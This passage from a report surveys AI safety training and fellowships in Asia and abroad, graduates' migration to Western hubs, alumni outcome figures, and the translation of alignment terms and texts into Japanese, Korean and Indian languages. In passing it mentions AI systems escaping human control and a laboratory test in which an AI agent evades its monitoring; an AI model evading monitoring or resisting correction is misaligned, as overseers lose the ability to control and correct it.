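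It is unclear whether RECAP went beyond a proposal, since its organisers have published no report, list of participants or projects from it. A shorter course ran in Singapore that September, with SASH's Valerie Pang as the main coordinator. *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, a participant's account, describes a group of 14 people from Singapore, Japan and five other places in Asia. The participant had been unsure about going into AI safety and came away willing to spend more time on it. The course was a useful introduction for this participant, but not a substitute for four weeks of technical training.

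The most unusual part of Ng's proposal was its other source of money, Singapore's AI safety institute. The institute already paid the project director's salary and had given Ng about S$30,000 to organise programmes for students at the country's two leading universities. Japan's institute, by contrast, runs no grant programme. The Singapore organisers also named their national institute as a possible employer for graduates before they chose any students.

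### Whether graduates can work at home

TARA lets people train without moving, but they still have to find work afterwards. In the project's proposal, its founder hoped that graduates would staff an Australian safety institute, which the government had not yet set up. He also cited Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic in California, as proof that Australia produces good researchers. Kidd saw easy emigration as an advantage of the project. Neither seems to have seen a conflict between building a local community and supplying people to foreign laboratories, and there may be none if the goal is to reduce the risks from AI.

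At least one of the pilot's graduates stayed in Australia. Broeren is studying for a master's degree there and is now TARA's programme manager. Jobs like this help the next group of students, but a training programme can't employ many of its own graduates.

Tokyo is a harder test because it has so few paid posts. Koskinen, an engineer, counts TARA among the programmes whose graduates have given up there, and also sees talent moving to the United States for better salaries. A part-time course has one advantage here, because somebody who kept a software job can wait for an opening or do research at weekends, while somebody who resigned to spend five weeks in London may need income immediately. However, only 45% of the pilot's participants were full-time professionals, so many of TARA's students may have no job to fall back on.

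The engineer argues that methods of verifying what a deployed model does will matter more to Asian governments than linear probes and other interpretability tools. The engineer's own job, on a government testing contract, supports this. But in mid-2026 nine of ARENA's 26 participants chose interpretability as their favourite week and only one chose evaluations, whose exercises several participants found less polished. A Tokyo course that wanted its graduates to find work nearby might do better to spend more of its 14 Saturdays on evaluations, though it would probably have to write some of the exercises itself.

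## Fellowships abroad and where their alumni go

People who finish a part-time course in Tokyo or Bangalore can write the code for a safety experiment, but many have never worked with a researcher who can tell them which experiments are worth running. Fellowships provide that supervision. The best-known ones take place in Berkeley, London and Cambridge and cover travel and living costs, so fellows from Asia don't need large savings to take part. Fellows are free to go home afterwards, but the people who supervise them, recommend them and might hire them are mostly in or near the city where they spent the three months.

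### From application to job offer

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. According to MATS's published account of the selection, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the others. On the main technical track, research skills counted for half of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS then multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly related to the projects they wanted to join, by 0.85 if it was close, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors, who ranked applicants for their own projects.

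An applicant who scores 80 out of 100 on everything keeps that score if her past research was on the mentor's subject. Equally good research on a distant subject lowers it to 64. This rule is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it disadvantages applicants from cities where nobody could have supervised related work.

Language may be another obstacle. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants for winter 2027 could not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular test allowed it. An engineer in Seoul who relies on one to polish her English at work would have had to write her application without it.

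The choice of mentors also limits what fellows can study. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. MATS planned to choose among the mentors using expert opinion about which research directions were best. A fellow from Hyderabad can choose from many projects, but only those selected by experts already in the field.

In winter 2027, MATS fellows will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $19,200, as well as travel, housing and weekday meals. The stipend alone is nearly half the average mid-career salary in Japan, which Koskinen puts at $40,000 a year. Mentors meet fellows for at least an hour a week, and most fellows also meet a research manager weekly. MATS allows remote participation if the mentor agrees, but strongly encourages people to come because it considers daily contact with other fellows and nearby researchers a core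 part of the programme. For the round that ended on 4 December 2026, it offered remote places only to exceptional candidates.

LASR Labs puts fellows in teams of three or four to write a research paper together, and they must work in person at LISA, the shared office in London. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a more individual programme in Cambridge. ERA interviews about a fifth of its applicants, then interviews the strongest again and contacts their references. It matches fellows with mentors only after accepting them, which should help people who don't yet know anyone in the field.

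| Winter 2027 | MATS | LASR Labs | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Berkeley or London | London | Cambridge |
| Length | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | $19,200 | £15,000 | £10,000 |
| Other support | Travel, housing, weekday meals | Flights, food | Travel, meals during working hours |
| Visa support | For Berkeley only | Yes | Yes |
| Possible next step | Extension of 6 or 12 months | Further work with the supervisor | Funded post of at least 6 months at ERA |

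The extension keeps many fellows abroad for much longer than three months. A MATS fellow needs a strong project and her mentor's endorsement to get one, and about 80% of recent applicants succeeded. MATS then arranges a monthly stipend, housing and computing power. It encourages fellows to stay in Berkeley, London or Washington, but they can work elsewhere if their mentors support it. An Indian researcher could therefore spend up to a year in Bangalore with a Western stipend and an experienced supervisor. MATS doesn't say how many people have done this.

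Mentors also help fellows get jobs. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their skills. Another 30 answers mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from the mentor, together more than twice as many as skills. A reference helps most when the employer knows the person who wrote it, and few employers in Chennai know a researcher at Redwood Research in Berkeley.

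In London, fellows can move even more directly from a supervisor to an employer. LASR Labs reports that many of its alumni have continued working with their supervisors, who have mostly come from Google DeepMind, the British government's institute, the evaluation company Apollo Research and leading British universities. The 13-week fellowship is partly a job interview, which helps both the fellow and an employer who would otherwise have to judge her from her CV. Employers in Asia seldom get the same chance to see her work.

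### Impact Academy's worldwide placements

Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship recruits more widely than any of these programmes, and sends each fellow to a host organisation instead of bringing a cohort to one city. *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* advertised three to six months of full-time, in-person work, with applications open until the end of 2024. The hosts included the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, FAR.AI, the London company Conjecture and the British government's institute. The listing on andpurpose.world also names Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

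Selection took four to six weeks after the first application, according to Opportunities for Africans' *Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025*. Candidates could show their ability with a first-author paper in machine learning, a year as an engineer at a leading technology company, or a top 1% result in a competitive exam. These criteria suit India, which has many engineers with excellent exam results and very few safety researchers. The programme also offered a training camp and help with technical tests and interviews, so candidates weren't expected to know much about AI safety beforehand.

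To find such people, Impact Academy offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a candidate it later placed, and it was hiring advisers to identify talent. Four successful referrals would have cost more than the $6,710 that AI Safety India needed to run its ten-week course. The comparison is a little unfair, because a funder knows much more about someone who has passed six weeks of tests than about a hundred beginners. Still, it suggests that money was much easier to find for taking one good engineer out of India than for teaching there.

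The announcement is unclear about the prospects of a permanent job, which matter to anyone deciding whether to resign from a good job for the fellowship. According to its summary, there "may be opportunities" to continue full time if the fellow performs well and both sides are happy. Further down, it says fellows who perform well can expect "reliable opportunities" with their host.

Fellows whose visas were late could start in one of Impact Academy's shared offices in a "global AI safety hub". This would keep a visa delay from ruining a placement, but a hub in another country may also require a visa. Singapore might be a more practical place to wait than London, and FAR.AI, one of the hosts, now has an office there (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*).

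There appears to be no public record of how many people the fellowship placed, how many of them came from Asia, or whether any host hired them. Its purpose is to place people, so the simplest evidence of its success would be a list of placements, which Impact Academy could publish without naming anyone.

### Axiom Futures' fellowship in Bangalore

Impact Academy also supported a fellowship designed to take place mostly in India, the Summer Pilot Fellowship, which Axiom Futures launched in June 2024 for advanced students and working professionals. Fellows worked full time for two months on a technical project with mentors from leading safety organisations. They received a stipend, housing and shared office space in Bangalore, plus a paid week in London.

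The programme used mentors from abroad while the fellows stayed in India. Fellows could get to know each other in Bangalore, which a remote programme such as SPAR doesn't offer, and they didn't have to arrange a three-month foreign visa. The week in London gave them a chance to meet researchers and employers. For some it may also have been the first step towards moving there, which would also have fit Axiom Futures' stated aim of helping talented Indians contribute to AI safety through their careers.

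Axiom Futures had strong links abroad. Among the people it lists, Kellin was a doctoral student at McGill University and Mila who advised FAR.AI on research, and Taufeeque was an engineer at FAR.AI. These are useful contacts for a beginner, but a team with such ties to FAR.AI may find it easier to recommend someone for a job there than to create one in Bangalore.

There is also no published list of this fellowship's fellows, no papers identified as its output and no follow-up of careers. With that information, it would be the best available comparison with MATS. Funders would have a good reason to repeat the fellowship if most of the Bangalore fellows were still doing safety research in India two years later, and it would also be useful for them to know if most had gone to London or back to ordinary software jobs.

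### How visas change the choice

A visa can matter as much as the research when a fellow chooses a programme. MATS provides American J-1 exchange visitor visas to fellows going to Berkeley, and fellows on these visas must take part full time. If a fellow has trouble getting one, MATS will probably offer her a place in its London office, as its *Summer 2025* also promised. But MATS gives no visa support for London, so the offer mainly helps people who can already enter Britain for the programme. An engineer in Bangalore who is refused an American visa may be unable to use it.

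LASR Labs supports fellows under Britain's Government Authorised Exchange scheme, a temporary visa route for approved training and research programmes. ERA also helps with visas. An Indian applicant who wants to work in London may therefore be better off applying to LASR, even if she prefers a mentor at MATS.

The timetable is also tight. MATS planned to send its offers for winter 2027 in early to mid-November, for a start on 19 January, which leaves nine to eleven weeks for paperwork and any consulate appointment. LASR also sends offers in November but starts on 11 January, so a fellow who hears at the end of the month has six weeks. ERA holds its last interviews in early October and starts on 18 January, which gives foreign fellows more time.

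A permanent job usually requires another visa, and the rules favour some nationalities. Singaporeans have a separate quota of American work visas, the H-1B1, under a free trade agreement. Indians, Japanese and Koreans have no equivalent, so many would need an employer to sponsor them for the H-1B, which is heavily oversubscribed. A large AI company can do this more easily than a charity with five employees. Visa rules may therefore push foreign fellows towards the biggest employers, or towards a doctorate.

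Some fellows return home. A fellow who goes back to Delhi because her visa has expired may strengthen the local community, but only if someone there can pay her.

### What alumni figures leave out

LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and MATS reports 80% for people who finished before 2025. Christopher Clay examined 647 public profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and also arrived at about 80%. Clay worked quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and did not formally define working in AI safety. The analysis counted only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field are probably less likely to do so.

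"Working in AI safety" can also mean very different things. MATS followed up fellows from its spring 2024 extension within five months and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were doing a doctorate and 17% had not yet found a job. Independent research is reasonable for a few months in London, where fellows have colleagues in the same office and several funders within reach, but in Tokyo people have often done it just before leaving the field.

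The 2025 alumni survey doesn't clearly show where MATS alumni work. For the most recent cohort, MATS reports 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI laboratories, so the categories must overlap or the figures must contain a mistake. In its summary, MATS gives a range of about 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations, and warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply.

None of these sources shows how many alumni came from India, Japan, South Korea or Singapore, or how many live there now. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants by gender and race but not by nationality. In mid-2024 MATS had no fellows from Japan, although its leaders wanted more Japanese applicants. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 alumni, and all 27 work for employers based in North America or Europe. ERA presumably picked names that would impress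 applicants, so the list could easily leave out alumni with less prestigious jobs, such as teaching in Chennai.

Clay's data could fill much of this gap. LinkedIn profiles usually show where somebody studied and where they live, and Clay offers the data to people with a good reason to use it. A volunteer could count how many alumni with a first degree from an Indian university now live in India. The count would be rough, because first degrees are an imperfect guide to nationality and LinkedIn locations go out of date, but it would be better than the present guesswork.

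Seventy-two fellows, or 11%, later did another fellowship. Among ERA's alumni, the share was 20%. Thirteen people moved directly between MATS and SPAR, the part-time programme with remote mentors. MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, so most of the 13 probably did SPAR first, and working from home may only have delayed their move to Berkeley.

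Fellowships also account for only a small part of the movement of AI researchers abroad. AI Spectrum India (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that India had the largest net outflow of AI research talent of any country in 2025. An Indian researcher who leaves after a safety fellowship might have left anyway for a doctorate or a job at a technology company. In that case, the fellowship had more effect on her choice of work than on her decision to leave.

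### Careers that led back to Asia, and some that did not

The clearest case of somebody returning to teach is Tan Zhi Xuan of Singapore. Tan did a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how machines can infer people's goals, and the Singaporean government paid for much of it. A profile by the state research agency A*STAR, *Tan Zhi Xuan*, lists an Open Philanthropy fellowship from 2021 to 2025 and a Singaporean National Science Scholarship from 2019 to 2025. According to Tan's website, Tan is now an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore with a joint post at an A*STAR institute, runs a laboratory on cooperative AI, and is recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

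Under the scholarship's terms, as listed in Scholars' Choice's *National Science Scholarship (PhD)*, people who take a doctorate abroad must return to Singapore and work for A*STAR's institutes or other relevant organisations for four years, or three if they studied in a non-English-speaking country. Tan might have returned without this obligation. But the state had paid for the doctorate and had a research institute for Tan to join, so a Western fellowship was clearly compatible with a career in Singapore.

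The return has already helped at least one newcomer. After becoming interested in AI safety, Jared Cheang joined the local community and took an online alignment course and a research module on cooperative AI under Tan. Cheang was a strong candidate who had also won a place on an accelerated master's programme and an offer of a doctorate, so he might have found training elsewhere. But students like him no longer have to leave Singapore to be taught by a specialist.

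In India, Taufeeque's career was more mixed. He graduated in computer science from IIT Bombay in 2022 and became an alignment engineer at FAR.AI. While working there, he also managed research for Axiom Futures' programme in India. People with Western employers can therefore still train others at home, but this part-time help depends on the employer allowing it and doesn't create a paid local job.

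Japan's best-documented cases are the MATS and ARENA alumni among the researchers Koskinen saw give up in Tokyo. Training abroad may have made them better researchers, but they still had no local employer. No public career history seems to show a South Korean attending one of these fellowships and later returning to teach or start a group. Koreans may well have attended, but the programmes don't publish nationalities.

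### Why placement counts can mislead

A programme can succeed while the local community shrinks. In an invented example, a city has 30 people working on AI safety and loses 20% of them each year, which leaves 24 after one year. A programme trains 20 new people, and eight of them continue in the field, four of them abroad. The programme reports eight successes, but the community gains only four people and now has 28. If two people who had left earlier came back, it would return to 30.

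| What happens each year | Reported successes | Community after one year | Eventual size if every year is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Four of the eight go abroad | 8 | 28 | 20 |
| Four go abroad and two earlier leavers return | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| All eight stay | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The last column follows from the rate of loss. A community that gains four people a year and loses 20% of its members stops shrinking when it has 20 members, because 20% of 20 is four. With six arrivals a year, it settles at 30. A funder who saw only the reported successes could not tell the last three rows apart.

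The programme still did some good, since the city would have had only 24 people without it. The example also assumes that everyone contributes equally. If one of the four who left could have supervised three beginners, the loss is larger than one person. If all four would otherwise have gone back to ordinary engineering at home, the local community lost nothing when they left, and AI safety as a whole gained four researchers. A programme could cover most of what matters by reporting its placement rate, how many alumni live in the country where they started, and how many of those have a salary.

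### Whether to move people to hubs

The best argument for moving people is that they learn faster near experienced researchers. One participant in PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship later called working at LISA "definitely an improvement" on working from home or in an office without other alignment researchers. Advice over lunch can save a beginner weeks of work on a bad idea. Funding also speeds up research. For autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or roughly $18,000 over ten weeks, which is more than TARA spent on its entire Australian pilot for 21 people.

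People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years put a lot of weight on having safety researchers at the leading companies. Building a research group in Hyderabad might take five years, and by then those companies may already have made their most important decisions. More than 200 alumni of MATS work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government's institute. One of them could change how a company tests its next model, which would protect people in India as much as in California. But Clay estimates that about 30 of the 647 alumni work at leading AI companies outside their dedicated safety teams, where some may be helping to make the systems more powerful.

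Hubs also produce new organisations. About 10% of MATS alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded a safety or security start-up, and Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists two organisations founded by its alumni, PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. An Indian alumna might use her contacts from abroad to start an organisation at home. But none of the six start-ups that MATS names as examples is based in the four countries, so founding one there seems to be uncommon so far.

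However, every departure may remove a future mentor. A beginner in Bangalore needs somebody two or three years ahead of her, and that is the person a Berkeley fellowship such as MATS is most likely to accept. MATS has 18 applicants for each offer, so it would fill that person's place with the next candidate, who might be nearly as good, while Bangalore might lose the only person able to supervise a technical project. This argument is weaker for exceptional researchers, who are hard to replace anywhere, and for people who had no realistic way to do research at home.

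The shortage of mentors doesn't always require people to move, either. At MATS in winter 2024–25, willing mentors were less scarce than places for fellows. Some of the mentors it turned down were probably less suitable, and others may have asked for more fellows than they could supervise well, but a few could have spent an hour a week remotely mentoring somebody in Singapore. The participant who praised LISA was comparing it with home and an ordinary office, so the comment supports shared safety offices in general but doesn't show that they have to be in London.

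A fellowship in Cape Town offers some support for bringing mentors to the fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded it and ran it with AI Safety South Africa, and the ten fellows included people from India and Singapore. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* quotes the director of AI Safety South Africa on its "phenomenal outcomes", but a host could be expected to praise the programme. It is too early to know where the fellows will work, but the organisers ran a research fellowship far from Berkeley and London with mentors from abroad, and a group in Bangalore or Singapore could copy the arrangement.

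For most people without a supervisor at home, three months abroad still looks like a good choice. The larger risk to the local community comes afterwards, when the extension and the first job offer both come from the host city. A funder could compete by offering a year's salary at a university or shared office at home, with the same mentor by video. In Tokyo this would cost about $60,000 by Koskinen's estimate ($40,000 in pay and the rest in taxes, insurance and administration), and a remote extension from MATS could cover part of it. The fellow would need the offer before her programme ends, because she has much less reason to consider it once an employer in Berkeley has arranged her next visa.

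## Translating alignment material into Japanese, Korean and Indian languages

The fellowships in Berkeley, London and Cambridge suit people who can already discuss research in English. Translation helps others, such as an official in Seoul who has to brief a minister or a student in Osaka who reads English slowly. Translators of course readings have to find words for technical terms, preserve the argument, and decide whether examples about American companies will make sense to readers. A publisher also has to buy the rights to books, and someone has to promote free articles.

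### The 2023 conference in Tokyo

The most detailed account of these difficulties comes from the Japan AI Alignment Conference of 11 and 12 March 2023. The London company Conjecture organised it with Araya, a Tokyo company led by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the event and some of the travel. The organisers planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part, according to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, with 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online.

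The first morning was meant to give everyone the same basic knowledge. Kanai talked with Jaan Tallinn for 45 minutes, and half-hour talks on alignment and on Japanese safety research followed. Participants then split into small groups. On the second day they gave their own talks and tried to agree on research proposals, career paths and funding sources. The organisers had also written a short bilingual memo for Japanese participants on the difference between AI safety and AI alignment.

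All the participants spoke English, but some much less comfortably than others. The introductory talk was too fast and too technical for many of them, and several wanted more of the field's history. Conjecture concluded that it should have had speakers use plainer language and talk more slowly, added Japanese translations to the slides, and included more bilingual participants who already understood Western alignment ideas. The first three changes are easy to make, but bilingual people with that knowledge were scarce in Japan in 2023, and no organiser could have trained more in three months of planning.

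Participants spent a lot of time on the word "alignment". It translated poorly, which made the idea of a "misaligned" system harder to grasp, and some thought this could hold back an alignment community in Japan.

Conjecture also thought Japanese participants started from different assumptions. It described Japan as more optimistic about technology than the West and attributed this to Buddhist and Shinto ideas. These ideas, it said, lead people to conclude that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would be conscious and aligned by default. One senior researcher from RIKEN said that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible but that living alongside one seemed possible.

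This is a lot to infer from one weekend. Araya chose the Japanese guests, and Kanai's talk was about consciousness, so it isn't surprising that many of them took machine consciousness seriously. Rob Long, a Western speaker, also spoke about AI sentience at the event. The RIKEN researcher's view doesn't depend on Shinto either, since plenty of Western researchers doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. The disagreement is about what to aim for, and a better Japanese word for "alignment" would not settle it. An alignment researcher would want to ask why a system nobody controls would leave people room to live.

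In a survey after the conference, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend, and nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned more about alignment. Conjecture didn't publish the number of replies. Western participants found the event less useful, and Conjecture believed that those who already knew the subject had made no progress on their research ideas.

After the conference, participants set up a Slack channel that grew to nearly 150 members, some began translating alignment texts, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full time. Conjecture could not tell whether the conversation would grow or fade. It has since grown, with ALIGN and later conferences in Tokyo. But AI Safety Tokyo was already meeting before the conference, and ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the conference caused.

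### Words for alignment, existential risk and loss of control

Translators can borrow an English term or look for a native word with roughly the right meaning. Both choices lose something.

| English term | Word used | Literal sense | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | アライメント (*araimento*), Japanese | The English word in Japanese spelling | The sense of agreeing about aims |
| Alignment | 整合 (*seigō*), Japanese | Consistency, fitting together | The idea that the system has goals |
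| Alignment | 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*), Korean | Lining up; in computing, sorting | The same |
| Existential | 存亡 (*sonbō*), Japanese | Survival or ruin | Disasters that people survive but never recover from |
| Existential | 실존 (*siljon*), Korean | Existence, as in existentialism | Some of the urgency |
| Loss of control | 통제 상실 (*tongje sangsil*), Korean | Losing control | Little |
| Loss of control | 통제 불능 (*tongje bulleung*), Korean | Being impossible to control | The change from having control to not having it |

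Many Japanese people know *araimento* mainly from garages, where mechanics adjust the alignment of a car's wheels. One reader who commented on Language Log's *Alignment* also thinks first of new tyres, but English speakers use the word for agreement too. Another reader remembered a manager saying "I am totally aligned with you". Japanese newcomers who know only the garage term need an explanation of "aligned AI", while people who know the word's use for agreement can guess what it might mean.

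The native word, *seigō*, creates a different problem. One Japanese encyclopaedia article describes a misaligned system as lacking *seigō*. That sounds like a machine whose parts don't fit together, but the worry is about a machine that works very well towards the wrong goal.

Specialists seem to manage with the borrowed word. Okamoto (2024), a lawyer, combines *araimento* with Japanese words to write of "legal alignment" and "value alignment" in *法律学としてのAIアライメント* ("AI alignment as legal science"). He argues that natural science alone cannot settle the questions of value that alignment involves, so Japanese legal scholars should treat alignment as a branch of law. In South Korea, 정 (2024) leaves "Alignment techniques" in English in *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, a comparison of Korean and foreign experts' views on AGI safety.

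*Sonbō* is a better choice than it may look. Japanese people use it when the fate of a nation or company is at stake, so it conveys urgency. It also avoids the Japanese word for "existential", which readers associate with Sartre. The volunteer writer bioshok (2024) uses *sonbō* throughout *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景*, a long introduction to the serious risks of AI and their history. The word leaves out some of the meaning of "existential", but bioshok supplies most of it by explaining that such a catastrophe would also destroy humanity's future potential.

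Korean public bodies translate "loss of control" differently. The Software Policy & Research Institute used *tongje sangsil* in *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), its report on safety institutes abroad, while slides from Korea AISI use *tongje bulleung*. Readers could understand either term, but the slides also translate "malfunctions", a main risk category in the International AI Safety Report, as "technical defects". In the original, that category includes loss of control, and a system that escaped human control might have no defect that an engineer would recognise.

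Even the term "AI safety" is unsettled. The Software Policy & Research Institute complained in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* (2024) that Koreans were confusing it with reliability, ethics, robustness and responsible AI, and had not agreed whether it covered companies' duties as well as technical problems. An organiser who advertises an "AI safety" course in Korean may therefore attract people who expect to learn how to make chatbots more accurate. Japan's AI Safety Institute borrows the English word "safety" in the title of its annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート2025*, but has also used the Japanese word *anzensei* in presentations.

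### Abstract arguments and concrete cases

Even an accurate translation may fail if the argument itself doesn't persuade people. In an online discussion in 2023, a lawyer who had helped found AI Safety Tokyo suspected that abstract arguments for AI safety would never catch on in Japan. The lawyer described these as moving from general premises about AI to a small probability of a very specific disaster, and then to a demand for urgent prevention. The lawyer contrasted them with arguments from context, which move from the same premises to a high probability of social disruption, and then to an urgent need for information. The lawyer thought most Japanese people would follow the second kind more easily, and compared it to the government's "agile" approach to regulating AI.

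Another participant agreed, having just spent a weekend in such conversations without meeting anyone who had worked on aircraft, nuclear power or other safety-critical systems. Japan is known for its aversion to risk, so this participant expected examples from those industries to be well received. A third thought newspapers were already making the abstract risks more concrete.

The advice is sensible for a first meeting, but the two arguments can lead to different actions. People who expect social disruption may support a study of its effects on jobs, while those who expect a loss of control may want limits on which systems companies build. A translator who replaces one argument with the other therefore changes the message. The lawyer expected both arguments to lead to similar actions eventually if the case for existential risk was sound, but gave no reason to think this would happen soon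 enough.

The choice of example affects which risks readers understand. In slides from May 2025, Japan AISI (2025) introduced AI's technical risks with the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. The customer went to court and won. The case is easy to understand in any language and teaches companies that they are responsible for what their chatbots tell people, but it doesn't explain why a capable system might resist correction. A laboratory test in which an AI agent evades its monitoring would be just as concrete and much closer to the alignment argument.

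There is also some evidence against the lawyer's view. Bioshok's introduction begins with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, and then immediately discusses human extinction. By mid-2024, members of ALIGN were discussing existential risk on Slack, mostly in Japanese. They are researchers and enthusiasts, so they may be unusually fond of abstract arguments, but they are also the people most likely to do alignment research.

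Nobody in the discussion had tested the claim. A local group could test it by giving half its new members an abstract article and the other half a version built around a Japanese case, then asking everyone a week later to explain the danger in their own words.

### What is available in Japanese and Korean

Commercial publishers have translated two of the best-known books into Japanese and Korean. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* proposes building AI that is uncertain about what people want.

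| Work | Language | Translator | Publisher | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Japanese | Akira Kurahone | Nikkei Publishing | 2017 |
| *Superintelligence* | Korean | Cho Sung-jin | Kachi | 2017 |
| *Human Compatible* | Japanese | Nobuhiko Matsui | Misuzu Shobo | 2021 |
| *Human Compatible* | Korean | Lee Han-eum | Gimm-Young | 2021 |
| US AI Risk Management Framework and Playbook | Japanese | Japan AISI | Japan AISI | 2024 |
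| International AI Safety Report 2025 | Korean | Korea AISI staff | Korea AISI | March 2026 |
| Core effective altruism texts | Both | Tlön | Online | Undated |

The Korean title of Russell's book means "How to make AI that coexists with humans", although the book is largely about keeping control. The RIKEN researcher in Tokyo also hoped for coexistence.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, where Yudkowsky works, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence at all. Each foreign publishing deal included translation of the book, but not of the 150,000 to 300,000 words of online material the institute was preparing. It asked volunteers to help translate that material (MIRI, 2025).

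Policy documents depend on governments for translation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* is a review of the evidence by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. The British government published summaries of it in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, which together with English are the six official languages of the United Nations. Japanese, Korean and Hindi were not included, so the governments of Japan, South Korea and India had to arrange their own versions.

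South Korea's translation of the 2025 International AI Safety Report took 13 months. Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) announced the official Korean edition on 4 March 2026, after the British institute had released the 2026 report. Korea AISI used its own experts to keep the terms consistent, and added cases from the Korean companies and universities that work with it. According to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), its director said in May that staff had matched 26 Korean cases to the 2026 report's framework, including safeguards, misuse and ways to reduce false answers. These additions make the Korean edition partly a local work, but they also take time, and a report on frontier AI goes out of date quickly.

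Much of the introductory teaching in Japanese takes place in groups such as ALIGN's course and the Alignment 101/201 study group. Directories of translations and organisations are patchier. The translation group Tlön maintains a multilingual database of effective altruism translations. One map of Japan's AI safety organisations, updated in May 2026, describes them in English. A spreadsheet for translators by Rose (2022) of Open Philanthropy had columns for Japanese and Korean, but Rose warned at the time that it was very incomplete.

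### Paid translation and its readers

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran the largest known scheme to pay for translating alignment material. It made about 40 grants worth around $950,000 in total, an average of roughly $24,000, mostly to people translating part-time into one language (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It did not publish how much went to Japanese or Korean translations.

The scheme attracted few applicants in either language. On 21 March 2023, nine days after the Tokyo conference ended, the funder added a note that it was particularly keen on Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The next day it raised the minimum commitment from 5 hours a week to 20, which ruled out almost anyone with a full-time job, including volunteers like those who had just started translating in Tokyo. In November it stopped making part-time grants and asked for people who would manage professional translators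 full time for at least six months.

Hiring professional translators doesn't necessarily reduce quality. In an Open Philanthropy trial in Portuguese, an intern compared translations by professionals and bilingual effective altruists without knowing which were which, and found the best work from each group about equally good. The intern was the only judge and the sample was small. Portuguese may also be an easy case, because it usually has a word closely related to the English term.

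Open Philanthropy also recognised that translated articles need to be distributed, and that readers who don't speak English may struggle to act on them because of where the jobs and events are. Benjamin Todd, a British effective altruist, had argued in 2018 that most translation should wait and that advocates should first talk in person to a few people with key expertise. Open Philanthropy agreed that translation works best alongside such contact, but saw no reason to delay it further for languages such as Japanese. The Tokyo conference gives both views some support, since some participants began translating only after meeting alignment researchers.

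There is very little evidence about readers. The announcement of the Korean translation of the safety report had 1,605 views, and a Korean guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 123, according to Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026). Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute wrote its own report on what "AI safety" means, which had 11,878 views, more than seven times as many as the translation. That report had been online for longer and on a different website, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read the document. Still, Koreans evidently wanted an explanation of the basic idea.

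Even a widely read translation can lead people to move abroad. One Japanese guide to careers in AI safety research advises readers to get a doctorate in machine learning at a good university, and mentions DeepMind among the employers that often expect one. The advice is accurate, but a reader in Japan who follows it may well end up in London, where DeepMind is based.

### Hindi and other Indian languages

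Translation matters less for recruiting researchers in India, because universities there teach most engineering and science degrees in English. An engineer in Bangalore can use ARENA's exercises in the original and join a BlueDot discussion without an interpreter. Indian groups can therefore skip translation work that Japanese and Korean groups have to do. Knowing English also makes it easier for the engineer to take a job in Berkeley.

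In the 2011 census, only about one in ten Indians reported speaking English. Courses in English can therefore train researchers while most voters, and many local journalists and officials, hear about AI risk only second-hand.

Little has been done to translate alignment material into Indian languages. Open Philanthropy's list of 13 priority languages included none of them. When a reader expressed surprise, the funder replied that it would welcome applications for Hindi and others. A volunteer website, *Democratising access to the world's best ideas*, offers Matt Shumer's 2026 essay *Something Big Is Happening* in Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, translated by GPT-5.2 and checked by people. The essay is a general introduction for non-technical readers to what AI is starting to change, not an alignment text.

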